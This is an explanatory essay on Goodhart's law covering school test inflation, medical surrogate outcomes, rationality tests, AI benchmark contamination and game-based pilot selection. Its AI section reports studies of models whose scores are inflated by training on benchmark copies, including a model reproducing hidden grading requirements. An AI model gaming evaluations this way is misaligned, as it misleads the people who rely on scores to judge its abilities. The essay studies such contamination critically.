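Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that relying heavily on a proxy can go wrong. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting people with high scores also selects people with good luck. It happens even when nobody cheats, and it is why the top scorer is rarely the most able. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes it as the easiest variant to deal with, because a selector can predict how far the chosen group will fall short of its scores.

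Extremal Goodhart happens when a relation that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers allowed for, so its readings stop tracking the damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. If the errors and the trait both follow bell curves, a higher score always means a higher expected trait level. If huge errors are common enough, the most extreme scores come mainly from errors, and pushing for still higher scores becomes useless or even harmful. For example, if an exam's answers leak to a few candidates, most of the perfect marks may belong to them.

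In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its relation to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who drills pupils in general exam technique. Scores on two exams may have agreed partly because pupils differed in technique, so they will probably agree less after the drilling. A teacher who alters the marks breaks the relation more directly.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own, like the rat catchers. How much damage they do depends on who they are. Suppose applicants' skill has a standard deviation of 1, and each score is skill plus luck, which also has a standard deviation of 1. A firm then sells a course that adds 2.5 points to anyone's score and nothing to their skill. For normally distributed skill and luck, the results are:

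| Who takes the course | Correlation of score with skill | Average skill of the top 10% of scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | .71 | 1.24 |
| Everybody | .71 | 1.24 |
| A random half | .53 | 1.02 |
| The less skilled half | .00 | 0.02 |
| The more skilled half | .85 | 1.31 |

If everybody takes the course, the selector picks the same people as before, but the applicants have wasted their money and the higher average score doesn't reflect an improvement in skill. If a random half takes it, the chosen group is somewhat worse, and about 98% of those chosen have taken the course. If only the less skilled applicants take it, the selector does about as well as choosing at random.

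The last row shows that Strathern's version is too strong. If the most able applicants are also the ones who take the course, the test predicts better than it did before anyone gamed it. To judge how gaming affects a test's predictions, a selector therefore has to find out which people are gaming it.

### Score inflation in schools

School tests have produced the best evidence on what happens when a score starts to matter. Researchers call a rise in scores inflated if it is larger than the rise in what pupils have learned. They usually detect inflation by giving pupils a second test on the same subject, one that teachers have had no reason to prepare them for.

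*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), by the American education researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues, describes a large school district that pressed its schools to raise their scores on a commercial test, then replaced it with a competing one. Third-graders' average maths score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and recovered over the next few years. After that recovery, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes. Pupils scored about half a school year lower on it than third-graders had when it was the test that counted. Teachers had apparently learned to prepare pupils for whichever test was in use, neglecting some of what the other one covered.

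Koretz and Sheila Barron found a larger discrepancy in Kentucky, which rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a state test. They compared scores on that test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that only a sample of pupils take and that has no consequences for their schools. In the mid-1990s, maths gains on the state test were roughly four times the gains on the national one. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise on the national assessment.

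Texas had the best-known testing programme in the country, and its scores were rising fast. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared those scores with the state's results on the national assessment. On that assessment, Texan fourth-graders had improved more in maths than fourth-graders nationally, so some of the progress was real, but they had improved less than on the state test. Texan eighth-graders had improved no more than eighth-graders nationally. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking quickly on the state test but growing slightly on the national one.

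The report came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. All its authors worked at the research organisation RAND, where another team had recently praised Texas for its gains on the same national assessment. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two reports as in direct conflict. They disagreed about how good Texas's results on the national assessment were, but the difference between those results and the results on the state's own test matters more here.

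A difference between results on two tests doesn't prove inflation. A state test follows the state's curriculum, so if teachers teach that curriculum better, pupils should gain more on the state test than on a national one with different content. This could explain part of the discrepancy in Kentucky and Texas. It explains the results in Koretz's district less convincingly, because both tests there were commercial products meant to measure ordinary third-grade maths.

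### When studying for the test is learning

Training for a test is harmless if the test covers everything the tester cares about. For example, a pupil who learns the answers to all hundred single-digit addition problems hasn't cheated, because there is nothing more to know about single-digit addition. Training is also harmless if the only practical way to get a better score is to improve the ability the tester cares about.

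Koretz and colleagues later classified how teachers respond to a test. Teaching for more hours, working harder and finding more effective methods all produce real gains, and cheating produces none. Moving time towards tested topics, matching lessons to the test's content and coaching pupils in its style of question can produce real gains or misleading scores. For example, moving a week from an unimportant topic to fractions is a real gain for anyone who cares about fractions, but not if the week came from an equally important topic that the test leaves out.

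A commenter on the forum LessWrong defended teaching to the test from experience. Studying for the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, had taught them to feel "genuine physical unease" at a bad argument, and they still felt it when reading newspapers. Another commenter thought that preparing for a set of experiments on reasoning errors would make most people noticeably more rational. Others doubted that students who did well on written questions would apply the same knowledge to their lives. These are anecdotes and guesses, but an experiment could settle the disagreement by assigning people at random to prepare for the test, then measuring the skill in some way they didn't prepare for.

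### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have thought carefully about the same problem, because they often want to know whether a drug prevents deaths without waiting for mortality data. They measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and hope that a drug that improves the surrogate will also prevent deaths.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s doctors knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats, believing this would prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether it did.

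Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept for the main comparison only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the surrogate in every patient who stayed on it. The trial's monitors halted the comparison early, in April 1989, for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) gives the final figures. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them.

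The extra beats had been a perfectly good predictor of death. Damage to the heart muscle can cause both, so the beats warned doctors which hearts were in a bad way:

extra beats ← damaged heart → death.

The drugs suppressed the extra beats without repairing the damage. They also slowed the electrical signals that coordinate the heart, which probably set off fatal rhythms in some patients. A later analysis of the trial found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw only treated patients might have noticed that those who responded best to a drug lived longest and concluded that the drug was saving them.

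The statistician Ross Prentice published a condition for a trustworthy surrogate in the same year that the monitors halted the comparison. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Besides requiring that S predict T, Prentice's condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The condition requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. The heart drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, which did predict death among untreated patients. If the condition had held, and fewer irregular heartbeats had always meant a lower risk, the drugs would have reduced deaths. The condition failed, because the drugs increased deaths.

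The condition is demanding, and checking it requires a trial that records both the surrogate and the true outcome, which is the trial researchers hoped to avoid. A surrogate that meets the condition for one treatment may also fail it for a new drug. Regulators still accept some surrogates. Blood pressure is one of the best supported, because several kinds of drug that lower it in different ways also prevent strokes.

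For a school, the treatment is preparation, the surrogate is the score and the true outcome is what pupils know. Prentice's condition then requires prepared and unprepared pupils with the same score to know the same amount, which is a strong form of predictive invariance. A school could coach a random selection of pupils, then give everyone the usual test and a second, unfamiliar one. If coached pupils did worse on the second test than uncoached pupils with the same score on the first, the coaching would have raised scores more than knowledge.

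### Testing people for rationality

Rationality, in the sense of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions, is harder to test than arithmetic because there is no agreed criterion for it. In March 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked readers of LessWrong, many of whom were trying to become more rational, how they would know if they had succeeded. His post, *Test Your Rationality*, argues that nearly everyone finds reasons to think themselves more accurate than others. Having studied reasoning errors is weak evidence of rationality, since an irrational person might study them to feel superior. Hanson therefore wanted people to state beliefs and score them later, using whatever tests correlated most closely with rationality.

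Two weeks later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, distinguished three kinds of test by their purpose in *3 Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009). A reputational test keeps teachers honest. An example is an occasional fight between martial arts masters from different schools. An experimental test can measure each of a hundred students, so researchers can compare teaching methods. An organisational test must work even when people have an incentive to game it, as they do when a college or employer uses the result.

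Yudkowsky thinks asking people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10 is good enough for an experiment, because random errors average out over a hundred people. But it would be useless to a hedge fund that wanted to hire the happiest applicants, because every applicant would say 10.

The most popular suggestion in reply to Hanson was to play poker for serious money. Its advocate argued that poker provokes irrational impulses, and that players who get angry, chase their losses or refuse to believe unwelcome evidence lose money. Other commenters objected that winning takes a lot of knowledge specific to poker. They added that it also depends on reading faces and hiding one's own reactions, though playing online would remove most of that, and that luck hides differences in skill for tens or hundreds of thousands of hands.

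The last figure is about right. Suppose a strong player wins an average of 5 units per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 90 units per 100 hands. For the average to be two standard errors above zero, the player needs (2 × 90 ÷ 5)² ≈ 1,300 blocks of 100 hands, or 130,000 hands. At 30 hands an hour in person, that would take more than two years of full-time play, which is longer than an employer could reasonably ask of an applicant.

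An experimenter could use poker much more easily. Suppose a course in rationality raised students' winnings by the same 5 units. If the experimenter compared a hundred students who took the course with a hundred who didn't, and the two groups were otherwise about equally good, only about 2,600 hands from each student would be needed to detect the difference with the same confidence. The experimenter would still have to make sure that the course hadn't simply taught poker.

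Commenters also argued over blackjack. A player can memorise a table that gives the best move in every situation, so the poker advocate argued that the game stops testing rationality once people play to win. Another commenter replied that most people don't learn the table or don't stick to it, so whether someone follows it is still informative. Both can be right, because following the table is a sign of rationality among casual players but not among applicants who know an employer will watch them play.

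Calibration tests are quicker and less noisy than poker. A calibrated person's statements made with 70% confidence turn out true 70% of the time. But if half the statements on a test are true, someone who answers "50%" to every question will be perfectly calibrated without showing any judgement. The usual remedy is to score each answer by the logarithm of the probability the person gave to the truth. Always saying 50% then scores −0.69 per question, while someone who is right 80% of the time and says 80% averages −0.50. However, this score also depends on knowledge of the subject. One commenter complained that a younger sister would win any such test about pop stars.

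A reputational test can be noisier than a hiring test, because it only has to expose teachers who have no skill. Its weakness is that masters may choose their opponents. An experimental test can be very noisy if there are enough students and nobody benefits from a high score. An organisational test has to measure each person accurately and be hard to fake, and none of the proposals clearly did both.

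Hanson argued in *How Spend Rationality Test?* that testing people's forecasts on unfamiliar subjects is fairly easy, but that people find it harder to be honest about subjects they care about, or when they don't expect anyone to check. People who know they are taking a test expect to be checked, so the test can't cover the second case.

Some readers of the forum later helped to run the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught these skills in workshops. Someone who had worked there for five years commented on Yudkowsky's post that the centre had done approximately no verification of rationality. A member of its core team agreed, and said the closest thing had been a programme to certify people to teach one class.

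### AI models trained on test-like data

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, which may include a benchmark's questions, close imitations of them, or practice in the same format. Developers have an incentive to include such material because customers and investors compare models by their benchmark scores. It can also get in by accident, since people discuss and copy popular benchmarks online.

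In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied the effect of practice in a test's format by comparing 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar multiple-choice questions and maths problems. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test.

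This remedy matches the second row of the table on coaching, where everybody gets the course if some have had it. It also helped to show what the newer models had learned. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead on the same questions. Practice at multiple-choice questions would explain that difference, but memorised answers would not easily explain it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as malpractice, and a model that handles multiple-choice questions well has learned something, though not the general knowledge that people took the scores to show.

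Training on close imitations of the test questions is harder to detect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that posed the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Developers normally filter out copies of test questions by looking for matching text, but none of the filters the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of these reworded copies.

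To see what such copies do, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while its accuracy on a different set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. Holding back some of a benchmark's questions therefore doesn't guarantee an uninflated score, because practice on the rest can raise the score on those too. The model was close to guessing on the detective puzzles, however, so they may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

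The programming results support the view that practice can build skill. Training on exact copies of half the MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 17 points on those tasks but only 2 on the others, much as one would expect from memorising. Training on reworded versions raised accuracy by 9 points on the same half and 7 on the others, and also raised it on a separate benchmark, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%.

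A higher score is hardest to credit to greater ability when the training data contained exact copies of the test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that including a single copy of a maths benchmark in the training data let small models do better than the researchers estimated was possible with clean data and any amount of computing power. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of leading systems, so the effect on those may be different.

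*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for such copies in four public models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, in the original order and including a typo. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems and 80% of the GSM8K problems this way. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

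The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The lower figure gives the model no credit for those questions, and its real ability probably lies between that figure and the original score. But the method misses any question that a model has memorised but doesn't write out.

The researchers also ran a test much like Koretz's, using 89 programming tasks and altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the fall may be because the altered tasks are harder. But that wouldn't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included requirements that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden grading rules. An automatic judge flagged this on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous version of the model.

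Outsiders could judge such scores more easily if they knew how much of each test was in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that the developers of most models do not publish this, and nobody else can work it out without access to the data.

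## Video games and laboratory tests as predictors of air-combat skill

Since the Second World War, the US armed forces have looked for tasks on the ground that predict who will fight well in the air. Their tests predict fairly well who will get through flight school, but evidence about how well they predict combat performance is harder to collect because most pilots never fight.

### Combat records

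During the war, the Army Air Forces sent psychologists overseas to gather evidence about combat performance and compare it with airmen's original test scores. According to *Psychological research in the theatres of war*, 16 officers and 31 enlisted men worked on the five main projects. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* (Draheim, Sibley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1953 book for the conclusion that both written tests and tests of handling controls strongly predicted success early in training, but were relatively poor at predicting success in advanced training or skill in combat. The Navy got similar results when it compared its own tests with pilots' nominations of good and bad wingmen.

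Trainees' ratings of one another may have been better predictors. Griffin, Morrison and colleagues (1987), in *Predicting Air Combat Maneuvering (ACM) Performance*, mention a 1968 Navy study in which such ratings, made before flight training, helped identify who later succeeded or failed in combat over Vietnam.

The 1977 proposal *An Air Combat Effectiveness Study (ACES) Program* called for a much larger effort. It contrasted the US Air Force, which had shot down only about 2.5 aircraft for each one it lost in Southeast Asia, with the Israelis, who claimed 60. Drawing on past selection research and the opinions of hundreds of aces, it listed 45 factors that might make a pilot effective in combat. According to the proposal, the services adequately tested only 10 of these on entry to pilot training, and it recommended tests for nearly all the rest.

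The evidence for this list was weak. Kill ratios depend on the enemy's pilots and on both sides' aircraft and tactics, so a better ratio doesn't show that an air force chose better people. Aces can describe what they think made them successful, but pilots who shot down nobody might have described themselves the same way. The proposal also noted that only one American pilot in twenty became an ace in the Second World War, but that figure doesn't by itself show how much of an ace's record is skill. If all pilots were equally skilled and averaged two victories each, about one in twenty would still reach the required five by luck. If the average were one victory, luck would produce only about one ace in 270 pilots.

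The better idea in the proposal was to check the tests against mock dogfights on instrumented ranges instead of waiting for wars. On these ranges, every pilot gets a chance to fight and a computer records the result.

### An Atari game with steady scores

Atari sold a home video game called Air Combat Maneuvering, the military term for dogfighting. In *A Video Game for Performance Testing*, Jones, Kennedy and Bittner (1981) had 22 people play it over 15 days to see whether their scores would become stable with practice. The scores did, meaning that people kept roughly the same rank order from one day to the next.

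Stable scores are necessary for prediction, and they are also useful for testing the same people repeatedly, for example to find out whether heat or a ship's motion makes them perform worse. But Jones and colleagues did not compare the scores with anyone's record in real or simulated combat, so despite its name, the game might have measured no skill more relevant to a dogfight than quickness with a joystick.

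Lintern and Kennedy (1984) treated scores on the game as a covariate in research on carrier landings, meaning a measure used to adjust for differences between people that the experiment did not cause. If game scores correlate r with landing performance, adjusting for them multiplies the unexplained variance by 1 − r², regardless of why good players land better. With r = .5, an experimenter could compare two training methods equally precisely with a quarter fewer trainees.

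### Eighteen pilots and 42 correlations

By the 1980s the Navy had a range of the kind proposed for use in 1977. It tracked real aircraft, simulated their weapons fire and recorded each fight for the debriefing. The Navy had seen the need for such a range in Vietnam, where pilots often failed to recognise when they were in position to fire a missile. At a naval air station in Virginia, visiting squadrons fought a unit that played the enemy. The unit's pilots then graded each visitor on 19 points, such as offensive manoeuvring and support for wingmen, and combined the marks into an overall grade.

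Griffin and colleagues gave two tests to 18 Marine pilots of the F-4 fighter who were visiting the range in 1985. One was a dichotic listening test, in which people hear different letters and digits in each ear and must attend to one ear only. The other was a test of coordination with hand controls. The pilots did each test separately and then both at once. The table gives the correlations for the combined session, with those that were statistically significant in bold:

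| Mock-dogfight measure | Listening, first scoring | Listening, second scoring | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | .43 | **.49** | −.14 |
| Situational awareness | .10 | .12 | .04 |
| Offensive manoeuvring | **.62** | **.60** | −.25 |
| Times shot down | −.27 | −.33 | .13 |
| Mutual support | −.16 | −.03 | .20 |
| Kills minus times shot down | **.49** | .37 | −.05 |

The researchers computed 42 correlations, including those for separate sessions and a comparison with flying hours, and only these four were significant. The coordination test, which was more like a video game than the other test, did not predict any of the measures.

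At the usual 5% threshold for significance, about two of the 42 comparisons would pass by chance if there were no real relation. Four or more would pass about 16% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they were not. The two listening scores came from the same performance, marked in slightly different ways, and correlated .93. Offensive manoeuvring correlated .83 with the overall grade. The four significant results therefore provide little more evidence than one would.

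With 18 people, the correlation of .62 has a margin of error from about .2 to .8. It would have needed to reach about .70 to be significant after allowing for all 42 comparisons. It was also the largest of the 42, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Griffin and colleagues wrote that the tests "reliably predicted" dogfighting performance in a small sample, which is too strong. Their recommendation to repeat the study with more pilots is better justified.

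### Mock dogfights as a criterion

Griffin and colleagues also examined whether the range's results were good enough to check tests against, using records of 125 Navy pilots who flew the F-14, a two-seat fighter. A pilot's kill difference (kills minus times shot down) correlated .76 with the overall grade. Kill difference and the graders' marks for situational awareness, energy management and mutual support together accounted for 78% of the variation in overall grades.

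The correlation of .76 between pilots' kill differences and their grades mostly shows how the graders arrived at the grades, and it can't show that either measure reflects skill. The graders knew the scores and belonged to the squadron that the visitors had been fighting, and kill ratios were a basic part of the grading. A pilot who had a lucky week would have had both a high kill difference and a high grade.

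The researchers called the grades reliable because the formula for predicting them worked about equally well in different halves of the sample. This suggests that the graders applied similar standards to different pilots. Measuring how much the grades reflect random error would require having the same pilots fly a second set of fights and comparing the results.

The kill counts allow a rough estimate of the error. If every pilot were equally skilled and kills came independently at a steady rate, the variance of the counts would equal their average, 5.63, but it was 7.84. Luck could therefore account for as much as 72% of the variation, leaving a reliability of .28. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate only .53 (the square root of .28) with kills. The true share of luck could be smaller, since each pilot flew a limited number of fights, but a single visit to the range is clearly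 a noisy test.

The counts may also combine two different skills. Some kills came just after the pilot had identified the enemy, usually from a missile fired head-on, and others came in the turning fight that followed. The two counts correlated only .14. Random error would weaken any correlation between them, but a pilot who is good at one may be no better than average at the other. The first kind of kill also depended partly on the officer in the back seat, who operated the radar. The number of times the officer locked the radar onto the enemy correlated .42 with head-on kills and .22 with kills in the turning fight. The counts therefore partly reflect the crewmate's skill as well as the pilot's.

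Among the 89 pilots who took eyesight tests, those who were worse at seeing faint contrasts tended to get their first kill sooner. Griffin and colleagues suggest that these pilots were older and made up for their eyesight with experience, since older pilots and those with more jet hours also tended to get their first kill sooner. An air force that selected pilots on the eyesight correlation alone would recruit people with poor eyesight. Experience hardly predicted the overall grade, however. Total flying hours correlated .07 with it, and hours spent in practice air combat correlated .23.

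### The Navy tries again

Shull and Griffin (1990), in *Predicting F-14 Air Combat Maneuvering (ACM) Performance Using an Automated Battery*, gave 66 F-14 pilots at the same range a longer set of tests, which took about an hour and a half. Pilots used a joystick, a throttle and rudder pedals to keep up to three cursors on their targets, often while doing the listening test. They also worked out the difference between each digit on a screen and the one before it. The Apple IIe home computer running the tests could not keep up when listening and tracking were combined, so the tracking became easier when it should have become harder.

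Of 435 correlations between the tests and the mock-dogfight measures, 15 were significant, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance. The significant ones formed no sensible pattern, and an analysis of all the measures together found no significant relationship. If a listening test correlated .6 with dogfighting performance among such pilots, the correlation would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of 66. The promising result from the 18 Marines was probably luck, or at least a large overestimate.

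Shull and Griffin suggest that the pilots were too alike for the tests to distinguish between them, because all had passed the same selection and training. They thought the tests might still be useful at an earlier stage, and their study could not rule this out. Suppose a test correlates .50 with dogfighting skill among applicants. If selection and training narrowed the group as much as taking the top 10% of scorers would, the correlation among fleet pilots would be about .23. If kill counts also have a reliability of only .28, the observed correlation would be about .12. The Navy would need to test more than 500 pilots for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

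The study therefore gives the Navy good reason not to rank experienced pilots by such tests, but little evidence on whether to use them to choose among applicants. To get that evidence, Shull and Griffin recommended testing people before flight training and following them through their careers. The Army Air Forces had tested a thousand unselected applicants before training, but followed them only through training.

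### Super Mario and student pilots

Testing whether a game predicts ordinary flying skill is much easier than testing whether it predicts air-combat skill. Bourguignon, Petrin and colleagues (2011), in *Can Video Games Be Valid Predictors of Success for the Private Pilot*, had student pilots at Purdue University play one level of Super Mario Galaxy, in which players run and jump through a three-dimensional world. Months later, instructors graded the students on a check flight. Among the 20 students who completed both parts, neither the time taken nor the number of coins or shards collected significantly predicted the grade.

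The game may still have predicted flying skill. The paper reports p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real relation. For time taken, the p-value was .12, which among 20 people implies a correlation of about .35, positive or negative. A true correlation of .35 would be useful, since hiring tests are often no better. But the margin of error around .35 runs from about −.1 to .7, so the data are also consistent with no relation. Bourguignon and colleagues misread the p-value as nearly an 88% ability to link the game with flying skill, but their recommendation to test more students was sound.

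One study used an action game partly because earlier research suggested that such games exercise skills pilots need. But the task most similar to the job isn't always the best predictor. *Flight Simulation Task Performance Predicts Military Multitasking Better Than Laboratory Measures* (Hilla, Stefani and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 German officer cadets, who shot at targets while doing sums and memorising radio messages. The researchers expected the best predictor to be a laboratory session with the same sums and messages, but a simple flight simulation predicted the cadets' performance better, by odds of about ten to one.

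The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the laboratory session because its score was the difference between doing two tasks together and doing each alone. Differences between two imperfect scores tend to contain a lot of random error. The cadets even got better at sums when the radio task was added, probably through practice. A task that closely resembles the skill being predicted can easily be a worse predictor than a less similar task if its score is noisier.

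### Gamers and the Navy's selection test

The Navy's current selection battery for aviators includes tests that look like a video game. Applicants use a throttle in the left hand to follow an aircraft up and down one side of the screen, and a stick in the right hand to follow another across the rest of the screen. Draheim and colleagues had 146 naval flight students and 119 enlisted sailors take these tests six times over two days. By the sixth attempt, average scores had risen by 1.4 standard deviations on the throttle task and 1.2 on the stick task, and people were still improving.

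The researchers also had grades from introductory flights in a small Cessna for 133 of the students. Scores on the throttle task correlated between .21 and .32 with those grades, depending on the attempt, with no clear change as people practised. Scores on the stick task correlated no more than .10. But in the students' official tests, taken about two years earlier on average, the stick task had predicted the grades (.22), while the throttle task's correlation (.15) was not significant. The researchers could not explain the reversal. It may be partly chance, because with 133 people each correlation is uncertain by about .17 either way.

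Practice is harder to deal with when only some applicants have had it. Unofficial copies of the tests circulate online, and the controls cost about $250. When the researchers simulated a mixed group by randomly using each student's first or sixth score on the throttle task, the average correlation with flight grades was .22, slightly below the correlations for either attempt alone (.24 and .27). A spatial-reasoning test in the same battery, introduced in 2013, stopped predicting training performance within three years, apparently because people had shared ways to answer the questions by simple arithmetic.

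Flight students who currently played more action games did better on both tracking tasks, with correlations of .37 to .45 for the throttle and .26 to .34 for the stick. The enlisted sailors showed no such relation. *Action video game playing impacts occupational screening for high-stakes professionals* (Cochrane, 2026) reports a similar pattern among male military personnel. In that study, flight students who played more action games started with higher scores and learned the tasks faster, while gaming was not reliably related to learning among the other personnel. Cochrane also worked on the 2025 study, so the two results may not be independent.

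At least three explanations would fit these correlations:

gaming → aptitude → score

gaming → score

gaming ← aptitude → score

A link between playing video games and scoring well on a laboratory test could have three explanations. Games may build abilities that also help people fly. They may help only with the test, perhaps by getting people used to the controls. Or people who already have good coordination may enjoy games more and so play more.

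Cochrane found that playing flight simulators, which are more like the test than other games are, was unrelated to how fast people learned it. This counts against the idea that gamers are simply used to the controls. But most people in Draheim and colleagues' study never played flight simulators, so such data are weak evidence about those who do. Another possibility is that keen gamers were more likely to find and practise on the unofficial copies of the selection test. The contrast between students and sailors fits this explanation, because only the students had a strong reason to prepare.

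An experiment could distinguish the three explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people who rarely play games to spend about 50 hours on action games or on some other pastime, then give everyone the selection test and flying lessons. If games build aptitude, the players should do better at both. If games only help with the test, the players should score higher but fly no better. If able people simply like games, playing should change neither test scores nor flying.

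The Navy could also use existing records to compare the flight grades of gamers and non-gamers who had the same test score. Suppose gamers score 0.4 standard deviations higher purely because of familiarity, and the score correlates .27 with flight grades. At equal scores, gamers' grades would then be about 0.11 standard deviations lower. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small gap, the Navy would need about 1,200 gamers and 1,200 others, far more than the 133 students in Draheim and colleagues' analysis. The result might still be unclear, because gamers may also be more able on average. If they are, then because the test has random error, they would tend to fly better than others with the same score, which could cancel out the effect of familiarity.

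The Federal Aviation Administration had to consider the same problem in the 1990s, when it introduced a test for air traffic controllers that looked like a video game. Young, Broach and Farmer (1997), in *The Effects of Video Game Experience on Computer-Based Air Traffic Controller Specialist*, studied 404 trainees who had already practised the test for two and a half days. Self-reported skill at video games explained a further 9% of the variation in how quickly they accepted new aircraft, after allowing for a written aptitude test. It explained only 1.3% of the variation in safety errors, so gamers were mainly faster. (The printed correlations have the wrong sign for this reading, but so do those for aptitude, which suggests that the researchers had reversed the scores.)

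An earlier study for the agency had found that the whole set of tests predicted training results equally well for people with much or little gaming experience. This was reassuring, but the correlations could be equal even if the tests gave gamers a few extra points.

Other laboratory tests have had mixed success. Burgoyne (2025) examined whether adding tests of attention, memory and reasoning to the scores the US military already uses improved predictions of flight performance. For student naval aviators, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. For student flight officers, who do not fly the aircraft themselves, the attention tests explained an additional 4.3% of the variation in performance. The samples were fairly small, so the difference between the two groups may not be real.

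### Predicting skill and teaching it

People who defend games as a measure of flying ability often cite an experiment with Israeli air force cadets by Gopher, Weil and Bareket (1994). The game was Space Fortress, which psychologists had used to study how people learn complex skills. Bourguignon and colleagues write that two groups of cadets trained for ten hours each, one concentrating on the game's particular skills and the other on coping with heavy demands on attention. Both groups later did better on test flights than a third group that had not played.

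This is evidence of transfer, meaning that playing the game taught the cadets something useful for flying. It is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between gaming and flying, because the researchers decided who got the training. But the third group seems to have had no alternative training, so the extra attention might have motivated the other two groups.

The experiment doesn't show that Space Fortress scores predict who will fly well. If ten hours of play improved every cadet's flying by the same amount, the average would rise, but the cadets' rank order would stay the same and might be unrelated to their game scores. Scores could also predict flying skill without the game teaching the cadets anything, because good coordination helps with both. An air force that wanted to use Space Fortress for selection would have to check whether, among cadets with the same training, the better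 players became the better pilots.

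## Strategy games as stand-ins for military command

An army cannot test its generals the way an air force tests a cadet, by grading a flight with an instructor, because most generals will never command in a major battle. For two centuries officers have practised command by playing games instead. This practice does not establish whether officers who win the games would also win in battle.

### What the games keep and leave out

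The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, recommends chess to officers as practice in planning ahead, weighing risks and reading an opponent. It concedes that chess has a serious weakness as a model of war, because each player can see all of the enemy's pieces. Chess also has no supply lines and no subordinates who misunderstand orders. The two armies are identical, the rules never change, and both players know that checkmate ends the game.

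Other board games include some of what chess omits. In hnefatafl, which the Vikings played, 24 attackers surround a king and 12 defenders, and the defenders win if the king reaches a corner. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, captured pieces change sides, so a player who sacrifices carelessly strengthens the opponent.

The New Atlantis' *StarCraft as Statecraft* argues that strategists should replace chess metaphors with ones from the video game StarCraft. StarCraft players mine minerals to pay for their armies and must scout to find out what the enemy is building. They choose among three civilisations that have completely different units but can each beat the others.

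Professional wargames are different again. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) uses a standard definition of a wargame as a model of warfare that involves no real forces and in which the decisions of players on opposing sides affect what happens next.

| | Chess | StarCraft | Professional wargame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forces | Visible | Hidden until scouted | Often hidden |
| Supply and production | None | Simplified | Depends on the design |
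| Opposing forces | Identical | Different but balanced | Set by the scenario |
| Goal | Checkmate | Destroy all enemy buildings | Set by the scenario |
| Who decides what happens | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Rules, dice or umpires |
| Danger to the players | None | None | None |

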